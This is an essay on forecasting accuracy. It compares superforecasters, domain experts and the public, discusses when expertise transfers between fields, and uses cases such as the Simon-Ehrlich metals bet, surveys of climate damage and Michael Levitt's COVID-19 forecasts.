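Tetlock's early studies had no superforecasters, because nobody had yet identified any. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, brought superforecasters and experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on relevant subjects. The questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. A few asked for the probability of human extinction, and nobody can score those forecasts yet.

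*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the forecasting procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up of only superforecasters or only experts. The organizers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again. The organizers offered prizes for accuracy and also rewarded explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

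By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the gap between a median forecaster and one who beats 57% of the field. This difference was not statistically significant.

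The institute's summary does not list those groups or give a separate score for experts answering outside their own field. If those experts formed one of the groups, they were at most 0.18 standard deviations behind the best. That would fit Tetlock's 2005 finding that in-field experts barely beat other experts.

A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which puts the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Individual participants beat neither a forecast of no change nor a rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, several times the gap between the groups. The median still did not beat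 the trend rule, although there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast.

The groups differed most on AI. Four questions were about AI's results on tests that researchers use to measure progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
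| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters did so much more. If each result counts as a yes-or-no event that happened, these probabilities give average Brier scores of about 0.58 for the experts and 0.82 for the superforecasters. The experts did better than the superforecasters on these questions, but both groups did worse than always saying 50%, which would have scored 0.25.

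The climate questions suggest that experts forecast rapid progress in their own field more accurately because they tend to expect fast progress, not because they can see it coming. On both climate questions and all four AI questions, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were more accurate only when the technology moved quickly. In 2024, making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

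The AI experts may have known more, or people who work with a technology may tend to expect a lot from it. Four questions can't settle this, particularly since all four depended on how fast the same kind of AI model improved, which makes them closer to one observation than four. Telling the two explanations apart would take many more questions, or a period in which AI progressed more slowly than expected.

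### Two tests from social science

Two other studies tested academics on subjects closer to their daily work. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (2023), Grossmann and colleagues, known as the Forecasting Collaborative, invited teams of social scientists to forecast trends such as life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. The teams received past data and made monthly forecasts for a year. In the first tournament, 86 teams submitted 359 forecasts.

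On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple rules, such as using the historical average, or than the combined forecast of 802 members of the public. This looks worse for experts than the 2022 tournament, where the public was far less accurate than the experts. The difference is probably partly because Grossmann and colleagues combined the public's answers, so individual errors partly canceled.

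In that study, teams with research expertise in the particular subject still forecast more accurately than teams without it, so a social scientist could be an outsider even when forecasting a trend that other social scientists study. Interdisciplinary teams and teams that used simple models based on past data also did better.

In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of an experiment. Online workers pressed two keys in turn for ten minutes under different incentives, such as higher pay or a donation to charity, and the experts predicted how hard the workers would try in 15 versions of the task. The average of the experts' forecasts was close to the truth and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts.

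An academic's citation count, rank, field and experience with this kind of experiment were all unrelated to accuracy. As a group, the academics were better than students and online workers at predicting the amount of effort. They were no better at ranking the 15 versions by effectiveness, which may be what someone choosing between incentives most needs to know. If citations and rank didn't improve forecasts within the field, a famous prize is unlikely to improve them much outside it.

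### Top forecasters against domain experts

Leech and Yagudin traced the claim that superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to classified information, and found that it compares different things. Some people have argued since the IARPA tournament that readers should ignore experts and listen to superforecasters, and this claim is their most common evidence.

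The underlying study, by Goldstein and colleagues, compared two ways of combining forecasts. The intelligence analysts used a *prediction market*, in which people trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast. The Good Judgment Project's number came from its best weighting method, which was about 35% more accurate than the analysts' market. But that method included forecasts from many ordinary participants, so it didn't test superforecasters alone. When the project's forecasters also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts. A plain average of their forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

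It is also unclear whether the analysts were forecasting in their own fields. Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review, pointed out that analysts specialize, and that the study can't show whether, for example, an expert on the Horn of Africa was forecasting the price of the ruble. If many analysts were working outside their specialties, the study compared skilled amateurs with out-of-field experts, and it doesn't show how either group would do against analysts forecasting on their own subjects.

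Leech and Yagudin found few studies that compare generalist forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of earlier work, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters did about 3% better. In other studies, the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to make a good combined forecast. Leech and Yagudin were nearly certain that skilled forecasters beat the public, but they thought the evidence that they beat experts was weak.

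They were also 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models. The results of the 2022 tournament, published three years later, suggest this is too strong as a general rule. One likely reason for the difference is that the 2022 tournament included many questions about unlikely events, which IARPA had tried to leave out and which favor a forecast of no change.

Researchers also chose the two groups differently. Superforecasters earn the name through measured accuracy, while most experts in these studies qualified through their jobs, degrees or publications. The experts still tied with the superforecasters in 2022, which suggests that their knowledge was worth about as much as the superforecasters' skill. Experts also selected for accuracy might beat both groups. Leech and Yagudin guessed, with only 33% confidence, that expertise plus basic training and regular practice was enough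 to match the best forecasters. With 40% confidence, they suggested that expertise might help more in complex fields such as machine learning. The tournament's AI results give this some support, though the experts may simply have been more optimistic about AI.

### When a credential helps at home

Specialists did best when the outcome depended on a technical process that they understood and outsiders did not follow closely. Nuclear weapons programs are the clearest example, because a country needs years of visible work before it can test a bomb, and people who follow that work know which countries are close. Specialists did no better than other educated forecasters on borders, and hardly better on elections or economic growth, where nobody can reliably explain what causes change and much of the useful information is in the newspapers.

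On questions like those about borders, a specialist who departs from the base rate should have to name the knowledge behind the departure, just as the laureate should, and not merely point to a long career in the field. The nuclear specialists could have named such knowledge for India and Pakistan.

How much accuracy an outsider loses also depends on the question. Whether two countries will go to war is closer to Tetlock's border questions than to the nuclear ones, since it depends on the decisions of governments. A physics laureate who forecasts a war may therefore be only slightly less accurate than a professor of international relations. The gap is small because the professor's credential adds little accuracy on this question, which doesn't make the laureate's forecast any better. If the question is instead whether one of the countries can build a working warhead, a physicist who has studied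 weapons may have an advantage over them both.

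## Why skill carries over between fields, and why it often does not

A physicist who forecasts a war may rely on trained intuition, general methods of reasoning, or both. Intuition rarely works outside the field where the expert acquired it. Some of these methods work in other fields, but not all scientists learn them.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman's experiments exposed flaws in intuitive judgement. Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who made good decisions by feel. The two spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found that they mostly agreed. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) treats intuition as a form of recognition, in which a cue prompts a memory that supplies the answer. It gives the example of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection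 before the blood test came back positive, but couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found the signs they were using, some of which weren't yet in the medical literature.

Intuition of this kind develops under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that the same cues tend to precede the same outcomes, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bet still wins more often. Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician seemed to have a knack for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid, but he was giving them the disease by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between.

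In *Competence in experts* (1992), the psychologist James Shanteau argued that researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how well experts perform because they had studied different professions. The admirers had studied professions such as physics, and the skeptics professions such as clinical psychology. He sorted the professions by how well their members performed.

| Performance | Professions |
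|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

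Professionals did well when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good and the things they judged stayed the same. Most of the poor performers had to predict what people would do. A physicist who forecasts a war moves from the first group to the second, because forecasting wars is the work of intelligence analysts, who were among the poor performers.

An engineer's hunch about a new pump is worth a lot after 20 years of testing pumps, because each one either lasts or breaks within weeks, and they keep breaking for the same reasons. The same engineer may have seen only five national elections in that time, each with different candidates and issues. Elections have useful cues, above all the polls, but testing pumps doesn't teach anyone to read them. Wages are a mixed case. Governments publish wage statistics often, so someone who forecast them a few months ahead could learn from the results.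 But a forecast that a new machine will halve welders' wages within ten years can be checked only once, after many other things have also affected wages.

The engineer will probably still have a strong feeling about welders' wages. Kahneman and Klein explain that people often answer a hard question by answering an easier one without noticing. When told that a student read fluently at age four, most people guess an equally impressive college grade average, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. An engineer asked whether wages will fall may instead answer whether the machine can weld. Hinton's advice about radiologists fits this pattern, since he had a good answer about image reading and used it for a question about jobs.

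Expertise has gaps even within one job. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail, and financial analysts may judge a company's business well without knowing whether its shares are cheap. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. This pattern is a reason to ask what an expert has done repeatedly, not only what field the expert is in.

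Kahneman and Klein go too far, however, when they describe long-term political forecasting as impossible. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's study made good 25-year forecasts, so some political questions have usable cues even at that distance. The two conditions also apply only to intuition. An engineer who looks up how often governments win re-election, and starts from that figure, doesn't need decades of experience with elections. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with those of simple statistical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in 8, partly because they treat the same information the same way every time, which people don't. An outsider who follows a simple rule may therefore forecast better than a specialist who relies on intuition.

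### Near and far transfer

Educators used to believe that hard mental work strengthened the mind for every purpose. For this reason Plato recommended arithmetic and European schools later taught Latin. The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who published his first experiments testing this belief with Robert Woodworth in 1901, found little support for it. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) describes some of his tests. People who practiced crossing out certain letters in a text hardly improved at crossing out parts of speech, and practice at estimating the areas of some rectangles barely helped with rectangles of another size and shape. Thorndike concluded that the mind consists of "thousands of particular independent capacities".

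Researchers distinguish *near transfer*, between closely related skills, from *far transfer*, between skills that have little in common. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, give the examples of studying algebra to get better at geometry (near) and studying algebra to get better at Chinese (far). *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering 21,968 participants who had trained their memories, played video games, or learned chess or music. It found near transfer. Far transfer looked small at first, between 0.04 and 0.19 standard deviations depending on the activity, and fell to between −0.03 and 0.02 when the researchers corrected for unpublished studies and counted only studies whose comparison group had also done some demanding activity.

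Some scientists who study cognitive training object that the programs are too different to lump together. Gobet and Sala reply that the programs' effects on unrelated skills vary no more than chance would produce, which suggests that none of them improves those skills. This seems convincing for the programs they examined. But a few weeks of memory exercises are very different from 30 years of physics, so the evidence bears only indirectly on experts, though it counts against the idea that physics makes people better at judging wars just by being difficult.

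Physicists may still be unusually clever, because clever people are more likely to become physicists. Lehman and colleagues mention a similar case, a newspaper article that recommended Latin and Greek because students who took them scored 100 points higher on the verbal part of a college entrance exam, though those students were probably abler to begin with. Someone weighing a laureate's forecast can treat the prize as a sign of intelligence whether physics made the laureate clever or merely attracted a clever person. But Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, say that transferring a skill also requires familiarity with the new subject, so critical thinking helps less the further experts go from their own field.

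### Which graduate training improves everyday reasoning

Lehman and colleagues thought that Thorndike's followers had given up on transfer too early. Thorndike had tested narrow skills, and nobody had checked whether years in a discipline taught more general ones. Lehman's team gave a 40- to 60-minute test to new and third-year graduate students in four fields at the University of Michigan, and retested many of the new students two years later.

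Some questions tested whether students could spot luck or a misleading comparison. In one, a mayor boasts that crime has fallen by 12% under an unpopular police chief, and students had to choose the fact that would most weaken this claim. The answer was that crime had fallen by 18% in the two most similar cities nearby. Other questions required students to work out which cases could break a rule of the form "if p, then q". The table shows how students' scores changed over the two years.

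| Field | Students tested twice | Statistics and research method | If-then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 24 | Large gain | Gain |
| Medicine | 87 | Gain | Gain |
| Law | 77 | No significant gain | Gain |
| Chemistry | 18 | No gain | No gain |

Practice with the test doesn't explain the gains, because scores on these questions didn't rise when Lehman and colleagues had 129 other medical students take it twice, about six weeks apart. The chemists who stayed in the program had started at about the same level as the other students, so a weaker start doesn't explain their results either.

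Only 18 chemists took the test twice, so the researchers repeated part of the study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), comparing first-year with third-year students. In the social branches of psychology, such as clinical and developmental psychology, first-years got 40.5% of the statistical and methodological questions right and third-years got 64.2%. First-year chemists got 29.0% right and third-years 33.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students in the branches of psychology closest to natural science, such as physiological psychology, showed no gain either, but there were only 17 of them.

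Lehman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what students practice. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with causes that only sometimes produce their effects, while chemists mostly study causes that always do. At the time, chemistry students learned no statistics in their first two years. Psychologists in the natural-science branches did learn statistical rules, but probably had less practice applying them to everyday events. By this account, years of working with messy data about people prepare someone better for a question about war or wages than years of working with clean laboratory systems, even if the laboratory work involves harder mathematics.

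The findings may not apply to senior scientists. In *Can Reasoning Be Taught?*, Nisbett describes asking people why a woman who returns to restaurants where she had an excellent meal is usually disappointed. First-year college students almost always suggested a cause, such as a change of chef. People with science doctorates nearly always gave the statistical answer, that one superb meal is often partly luck and the next will probably be closer to the restaurant's average. Scientists may learn this after their second year, or people who already think this way may be more likely to finish a doctorate. Either way, a forecaster can use the idea to predict that an unusually violent year on a border will probably be followed by a calmer one.

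Nisbett reports that less than an hour of instruction in why large samples are more reliable than small ones improved people's answers to everyday problems for at least several weeks. A whole course in formal logic had no effect on everyday if-then problems. He thinks people learn to use a rule when it refines something they already half understand. Economists at Michigan also used cost-benefit rules, such as ignoring money already spent, much more often than biologists and humanities professors did. Training seems to teach particular tools, so it helps to ask which ones an expert has learned.

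### What predicted accuracy in the Good Judgment Project

People who do well on a quiz don't necessarily forecast well. The Good Judgment Project tested the effect of training on forecasts directly by choosing at random which forecasters received a short module on ideas such as base rates, averaging several estimates and common biases. The training improved accuracy in all four years of the tournament. Tetlock and colleagues credit it with an improvement of about 10%, and teamwork with about another 10%.

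Kokotajlo reports that trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used, and that only one principle, using comparison classes to find a base rate, was associated with significantly better forecasts. The forecasters chose their own labels, so the evidence is only suggestive, but a scientist from any field could learn the technique in an afternoon.

The best forecasters were more intelligent than the rest, knew more about politics and were more open-minded, in that they treated their beliefs as guesses to test. They also spent longer on each question and revised their forecasts more. A statistical model that combined such traits had a correlation of 0.64 with accuracy. The correlation between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next was almost the same, so a year of scores predicted accuracy about as well as all the traits together. A physics laureate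 probably has the intelligence but may lack the political knowledge, and a prize is little evidence of open-mindedness.

Accuracy on some of the tournament's questions was strongly correlated with accuracy on others, even though the subjects ranged from oil prices to the leadership of Zimbabwe. This is the best evidence that forecasting skill transfers between subjects. But all of the questions were about world affairs, and nobody compared the forecasters' accuracy on them with their accuracy in predicting events in their own professions.

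Tetlock makes the stronger claim that an attitude he calls "perpetual beta", a commitment to revising one's beliefs and improving oneself, was about three times as powerful as intelligence in predicting who became a superforecaster. Kokotajlo looked for the data behind this claim and found neither a source nor a definition of how Tetlock measured perpetual beta. Until someone publishes both, it is safer to rely on the correlations above.

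Practice helps only if forecasters find out how they did. Tetlock advises them to score their predictions because reading the news and writing down probabilities is not enough. Tournaments provide the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary and that forecasters seldom get in politics. This may be why people with no background in foreign affairs could become good at forecasting them within a year or two.

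### Confidence without knowledge

Experts may feel as sure of themselves in a field where they have had no feedback as they do in their own. Kahneman discovered this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt he got to know each of them and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as certain about the next candidate.

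People can feel that they know things that don't exist, which Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning call "overclaiming" in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*, they asked 100 people to rate their knowledge of personal finance in general and of 15 financial terms. Three of the terms, including "annualized credit", were invented. The more people thought they knew about finance, the more familiar they said the invented terms were, regardless of how much they actually knew. The link remained when another group was warned that some terms would be fake.

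In another experiment, some participants took an easy quiz about famous American cities, others took a hard quiz about obscure places, and the rest took none. The easy quiz made participants feel more knowledgeable about geography and more likely to claim to know places that don't exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024), in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, combined 17 studies and found that people who knew more about a subject claimed somewhat less false knowledge, especially if they also saw themselves as experts. Han and Dunning (2024), in *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, tested experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than non-experts overall, but when they were wrong, they were at least as sure of their answers as non-experts were.

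None of these experiments tested whether eminence in one field makes people feel expert in another. People overclaimed more on subjects they thought they knew well, so a physicist who feels ignorant about politics shouldn't be especially prone to overclaim there. The risk is greater with a laureate who has discussed world affairs with ministers for years and feels confident about them, but has not studied them and so lacks the knowledge that would keep that confidence in check.

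Tetlock's hedgehogs bring their one big idea into new fields along with their confidence. He identified them with a questionnaire about their style of thinking, and he describes them as impatient with anyone who doesn't understand the idea. A physicist who explains every war as spreading like an avalanche is a hedgehog, whereas a fox would treat the avalanche as one comparison among several.

Hedgehogs are a problem inside their own fields too. Tetlock and colleagues report that experts who disliked open questions were especially likely to overrate their long-range forecasts on their own subject. Tetlock still finds hedgehogs useful, because they work out their ideas in detail and raise questions that foxes can use in their forecasts. A reader can likewise consider whether the physicist's avalanche idea should change their own estimate, and ignore the physicist's number.

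### Questions to ask about a forecaster

These questions can be answered from an expert's career and public statements.

1. Does the expert's own field give quick, clear feedback? People who get it tend to know their limits. Kahneman and Klein note that engineers and weather forecasters usually decline to judge matters outside their competence, so when one of them does make such a forecast, it is worth finding out why.
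2. Does the expert regularly work with noisy data, preferably about people? An epidemiologist does, and a pure mathematician may not.
3. What has the expert studied in the new field? Someone who has studied it seriously can name the main researchers who disagree with the forecast and explain their reasons.
4. Has anyone scored the expert's forecasts on this subject? A long scored record counts for more than the rest of this list, and someone who has a good one deserves a hearing whatever the other answers are.
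5. Can the expert say what would change the forecast? A useful answer names an event and a date, for example that the chance of war would fall from 60% to 30% if the two countries signed a border treaty by next summer.

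## How scientists and engineers have done outside their specialties

Famous blunders are a poor guide to how often experts are wrong, because people retell striking mistakes more often than unremarkable forecasts. A fairer test is to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out, then count how many were wrong.

### Systematic counts

In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions about new technologies and their effects with what actually happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular technology was unrelated to it. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change.

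Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology significantly less accurately than they predicted the technical changes themselves. An engineer of 1910 might have seen that cars would become cheap and reliable without foreseeing suburbs or supermarkets. Hinton made the same kind of error about radiologists, foreseeing that the machines would work but misjudging their consequences.

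People seldom publish a prediction unless it is at least a little surprising, so these forecasts were probably harder than average. The low overall success rate is therefore weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. Wise's comparisons between groups are more useful, although the groups may have chosen questions of different difficulty.

In a 1967 book, Herman Kahn, who had trained as a physicist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, reports that reviewers judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, so the success rate in the other fields was lower than the overall rate. A person's record with one technology may therefore be a weak guide to their record with another.

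*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to put the date too late as too early, so a reader can't correct an expert's date by always adding a few years.

Few individual scientists have had their predictions scored. The programmer Dan Luu reviewed the predictions of several well-known futurists, including Gerard O'Neill, a physicist known for his plans for space colonies. Most of O'Neill's predictions were too far in the future to judge, and few of the rest seem to have come true. Luu found much better records among people who wrote about their own industry, such as Bill Gates.

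In a 1950 study, Abraham Kaplan, A. L. Skogstad and M. A. Girshick asked people to predict social and technological events in the near future. Groups were right more often than individuals working alone. This early example of the advantage of pooled forecasts suggests that a single eminent forecaster starts at a disadvantage whatever the subject.

### Paul Ehrlich and the price of metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made his reputation studying butterfly populations and helped introduce the idea that species such as caterpillars and the plants they eat drive each other's evolution. But his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* made him famous for forecasting that a growing population would run short of food and raw materials.

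The economist Julian Simon thought the opposite and offered to bet on it, letting Ehrlich choose the materials. Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with advice from John Harte and John Holdren, both physicists by training. According to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025), the two men put $200 on each metal in September 1980 and agreed to compare inflation-adjusted prices ten years later. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less.

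All five metals became cheaper. Tin and tungsten fell by more than 60%, copper by about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly. Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576. In the same year he won a MacArthur Fellowship and the Crafoord Prize, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives in fields that have no Nobel. The Crafoord was for his work on fragmented populations, according to Stanford University's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026). That expertise was relevant to forecasting butterfly populations, but not metal prices.

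Ehrlich's forecast left out how higher prices encourage mining companies to look for new deposits and manufacturers to use less metal or switch to another. Caterpillars that run out of their host plant can't respond this way, so the models that a population biologist knows best are of little use for forecasting metal prices. The world now produces 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel a year as it did in 1900, at prices that are not much different.

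Simon's win doesn't prove that he understood scarcity and Ehrlich didn't, though people often tell the story that way. In *Luck or Skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007, using the same five metals. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 bets, with an average gain of 10.5%. He would also have won 59.0% of 83 bets over 25-year periods. The decade of the actual bet was among the 15 worst for him.

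These periods overlap heavily, so the 98 bets contain only about ten separate decades of evidence. A bet from 1970 to 1980, for example, shares nine years with one from 1971 to 1981. The result also depends on the method. Our World in Data looked at each metal separately, decade by decade, and found that the two men would each have won about half the time. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, by Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, extends the data to 2019 and supports Simon's side.

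The reruns suggest that in 1980 the chance of a rise over ten years was about 50% or 60%, so neither man had good reason to be confident about that decade. Metal prices depend on recessions, cartels and wars as well as scarcity, and ten years is too short for the effect of scarcity to be clear. Simon's original challenge was about long-run prices, and he was closer to the truth on those, since the prices of these metals have barely changed in more than a century.

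The bet is therefore weak evidence against Ehrlich as a forecaster, just as one bad question was weak evidence against the trained teams in the Good Judgment Project. His other forecasts count for more. He predicted widespread famines, but food supply per person has grown since the 1980s. He also said he would take even money that "England will not exist in the year 2000". Someone who trusted Ehrlich's forecasts because of his standing as a biologist would have been badly misled about food, even though food is much closer to biology than tungsten is.

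### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

The economist William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel for his work on climate, asked 19 experts how much economic output the world would lose to global warming. In *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), he described an enormous difference between the estimates of mainstream economists and those of natural scientists. The table gives the average of each group's middle estimates, taken from *Climate Change Policy* (Roughgarden and Schneider, 1999).

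| Group | Loss of world output from 3°C of warming by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |

The natural scientists expected almost nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as the mainstream economists did. People have cited this gap ever since, but the natural scientists' figure almost certainly comes from just two people. Roughgarden and Schneider print the answers of the 18 people who completed this part of the survey, without names. The natural scientists' averages, including those for their high and low estimates, exactly match the averages of two respondents. One expected a loss of 21%, about four times the other's 5%.

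Part of the gap also came from what people counted as damage. Respondents who expected heavy damage tended to put more of it outside the national accounts, in things that have no market price, such as lost species. So respondents disagreed about values and accounting as well as about the future.

Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran a much bigger survey in 2016, reported in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (Pindyck 2018). He emailed 6,833 researchers with highly cited publications on climate change, and about 1,000 replied. He asked how much lower world GDP would be in 2066 because of climate change if governments took no further steps to cut emissions. Among respondents with complete answers, 113 economists gave a most likely loss of 8.6% on average, and 220 climate scientists gave 12.1%.

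The gap had shrunk from a factor of almost nine to 1.4. The surveys asked different questions, and Pindyck's economists all worked on climate, so they are more comparable to Nordhaus's environmental economists than to his mainstream ones. Even on that comparison, the gap shrank from a factor of two to 1.4. Only about 9% of the people Pindyck contacted gave usable answers, and those who worry most about climate change may have been more willing to reply.

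Economists and climate scientists still differed more about policy. Pindyck used each person's answers to calculate the *social cost of carbon*, the damage that an extra ton of carbon dioxide does. It came to about $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists, when the US government's figure was roughly $40. Most of the cost comes from the probability of a disaster, such as a 20% loss of GDP. Respondents who felt sure of their probabilities thought disasters less likely, and their answers implied a cost of $108 to $138.

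Economists have since moved further from the low figures. Those surveyed in 2015 by the Institute for Policy Integrity, a research center at New York University, expected a loss of about 10% of GDP at 3°C of warming. In its 2021 survey, 738 economists widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably exceed the costs. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) gives a loss of 7% at 3°C, based on a *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of many studies. That is close to the estimate from the few environmental economists Nordhaus surveyed in the 1990s. Some newer estimates are far higher. *Have Economists Been Underestimating the Cost of Climate Change* reports that Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig put the long-run loss at more than 20% for 1°C of permanent warming.

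The early estimates were low partly because they relied on climate science that economists had misread. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, examine how Nordhaus justified leaving out *tipping points*, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. Nordhaus cited a 2008 paper by the climate scientist Timothy Lenton as finding that, below 3°C of warming, no critical tipping point would take less than 300 years. But the paper had named Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as at risk below 2°C. The 300 years was the time Greenland's ice would take to melt after passing its threshold, not the time left before passing it.

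Nordhaus was trespassing too, in Ballantyne's sense, because his forecast of economic loss depended on a climate-science estimate that he made himself. He put the chance that the Atlantic's main system of currents would collapse at 0.6% with 3°C of warming, but that risk still accounted for about half of his total estimated damage. When Lenton and others put climate scientists' probabilities of tipping points into Nordhaus's model, the social cost of carbon rose by as much as eight times.

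Keen and colleagues are right about the tipping points, but they go too far in wanting policymakers to reject the economists' estimates as unscientific and give science-based approaches precedence. Knowing how hot Jakarta will get isn't enough to predict how many factories there will move or install air conditioning. Economists have also done much of the work of correcting the low estimates.

Economists have also corrected estimates that were too high or too certain. In 2024, researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published a widely reported estimate in *Nature* that climate change would cut global income by 19% by midcentury. Economists found errors in the data, and the journal retracted the paper in December 2025. The Associated Press's *Researchers slightly lower study's estimate of drop in global income* (2025) reports that faulty figures for Uzbekistan in the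 late 1990s strongly influenced the results. The revised estimate was 17%, and the researchers' confidence that damage by midcentury would cost more than preventing it fell from 99% to 91%.

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, because the world has not warmed by 3°C. A reader in 1994 could have known that two natural scientists disagreed strongly with a dozen or so economists, partly about physical risks. The natural scientists' views deserved a lot of weight on those risks and much less on the GDP estimate. A reader who weighted them this way would have raised the estimate from 1.5%, as economists later did.

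### Michael Levitt and COVID-19

Michael Levitt shared the 2013 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computer models of large molecules. Early in 2020, he began analyzing China's daily counts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. He noticed that the totals were still rising, but their daily percentage growth was falling steadily. In February he extended that trend and forecast about 80,000 cases and 3,250 deaths. China's official counts in mid-March were very close to both numbers.

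He then applied the method elsewhere. In March he said he would be surprised if Israel had more than ten deaths, but it had more than 3,000 by the end of the year. On July 25 he wrote that COVID-19 in the United States would be finished in four weeks, with fewer than 170,000 reported deaths. The country passed 170,000 deaths in mid-August, reached about 350,000 by the end of December, and eventually had more than a million.

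Levitt defined the end of the epidemic as the return of deaths from all causes to their normal level, and he said that reported COVID-19 deaths might continue after August 25. But deaths from all causes also stayed above normal, so the forecast failed by his own definition.

Levitt's COVID-19 curve fitted one wave at a time and didn't explain why growth slows. In China, growth slowed while the government was keeping hundreds of millions of people at home. In the United States, people met each other again, the weather drove them indoors, and the virus spread through places it had missed. Extrapolating a trend works well when its causes stay the same, but during an epidemic people react to the numbers, which changes the trend. Levitt's mathematical skill carried over to the new data, but his knowledge of molecules gave him no way to tell when the pattern would break.

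The specialists also struggled. In April 2020, Gabriel Recchia, Alexandra Freeman and David Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the British public. Everyone made four forecasts about the pandemic up to the end of the year, such as the number of deaths in the country, and gave a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer.

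For a well-calibrated person, three of the four ranges would have contained the correct answer. The experts averaged 1.8 and seriously underestimated how bad the pandemic would get. Members of the public were less accurate and less well calibrated, even those who scored in the top quarter on a numeracy test.

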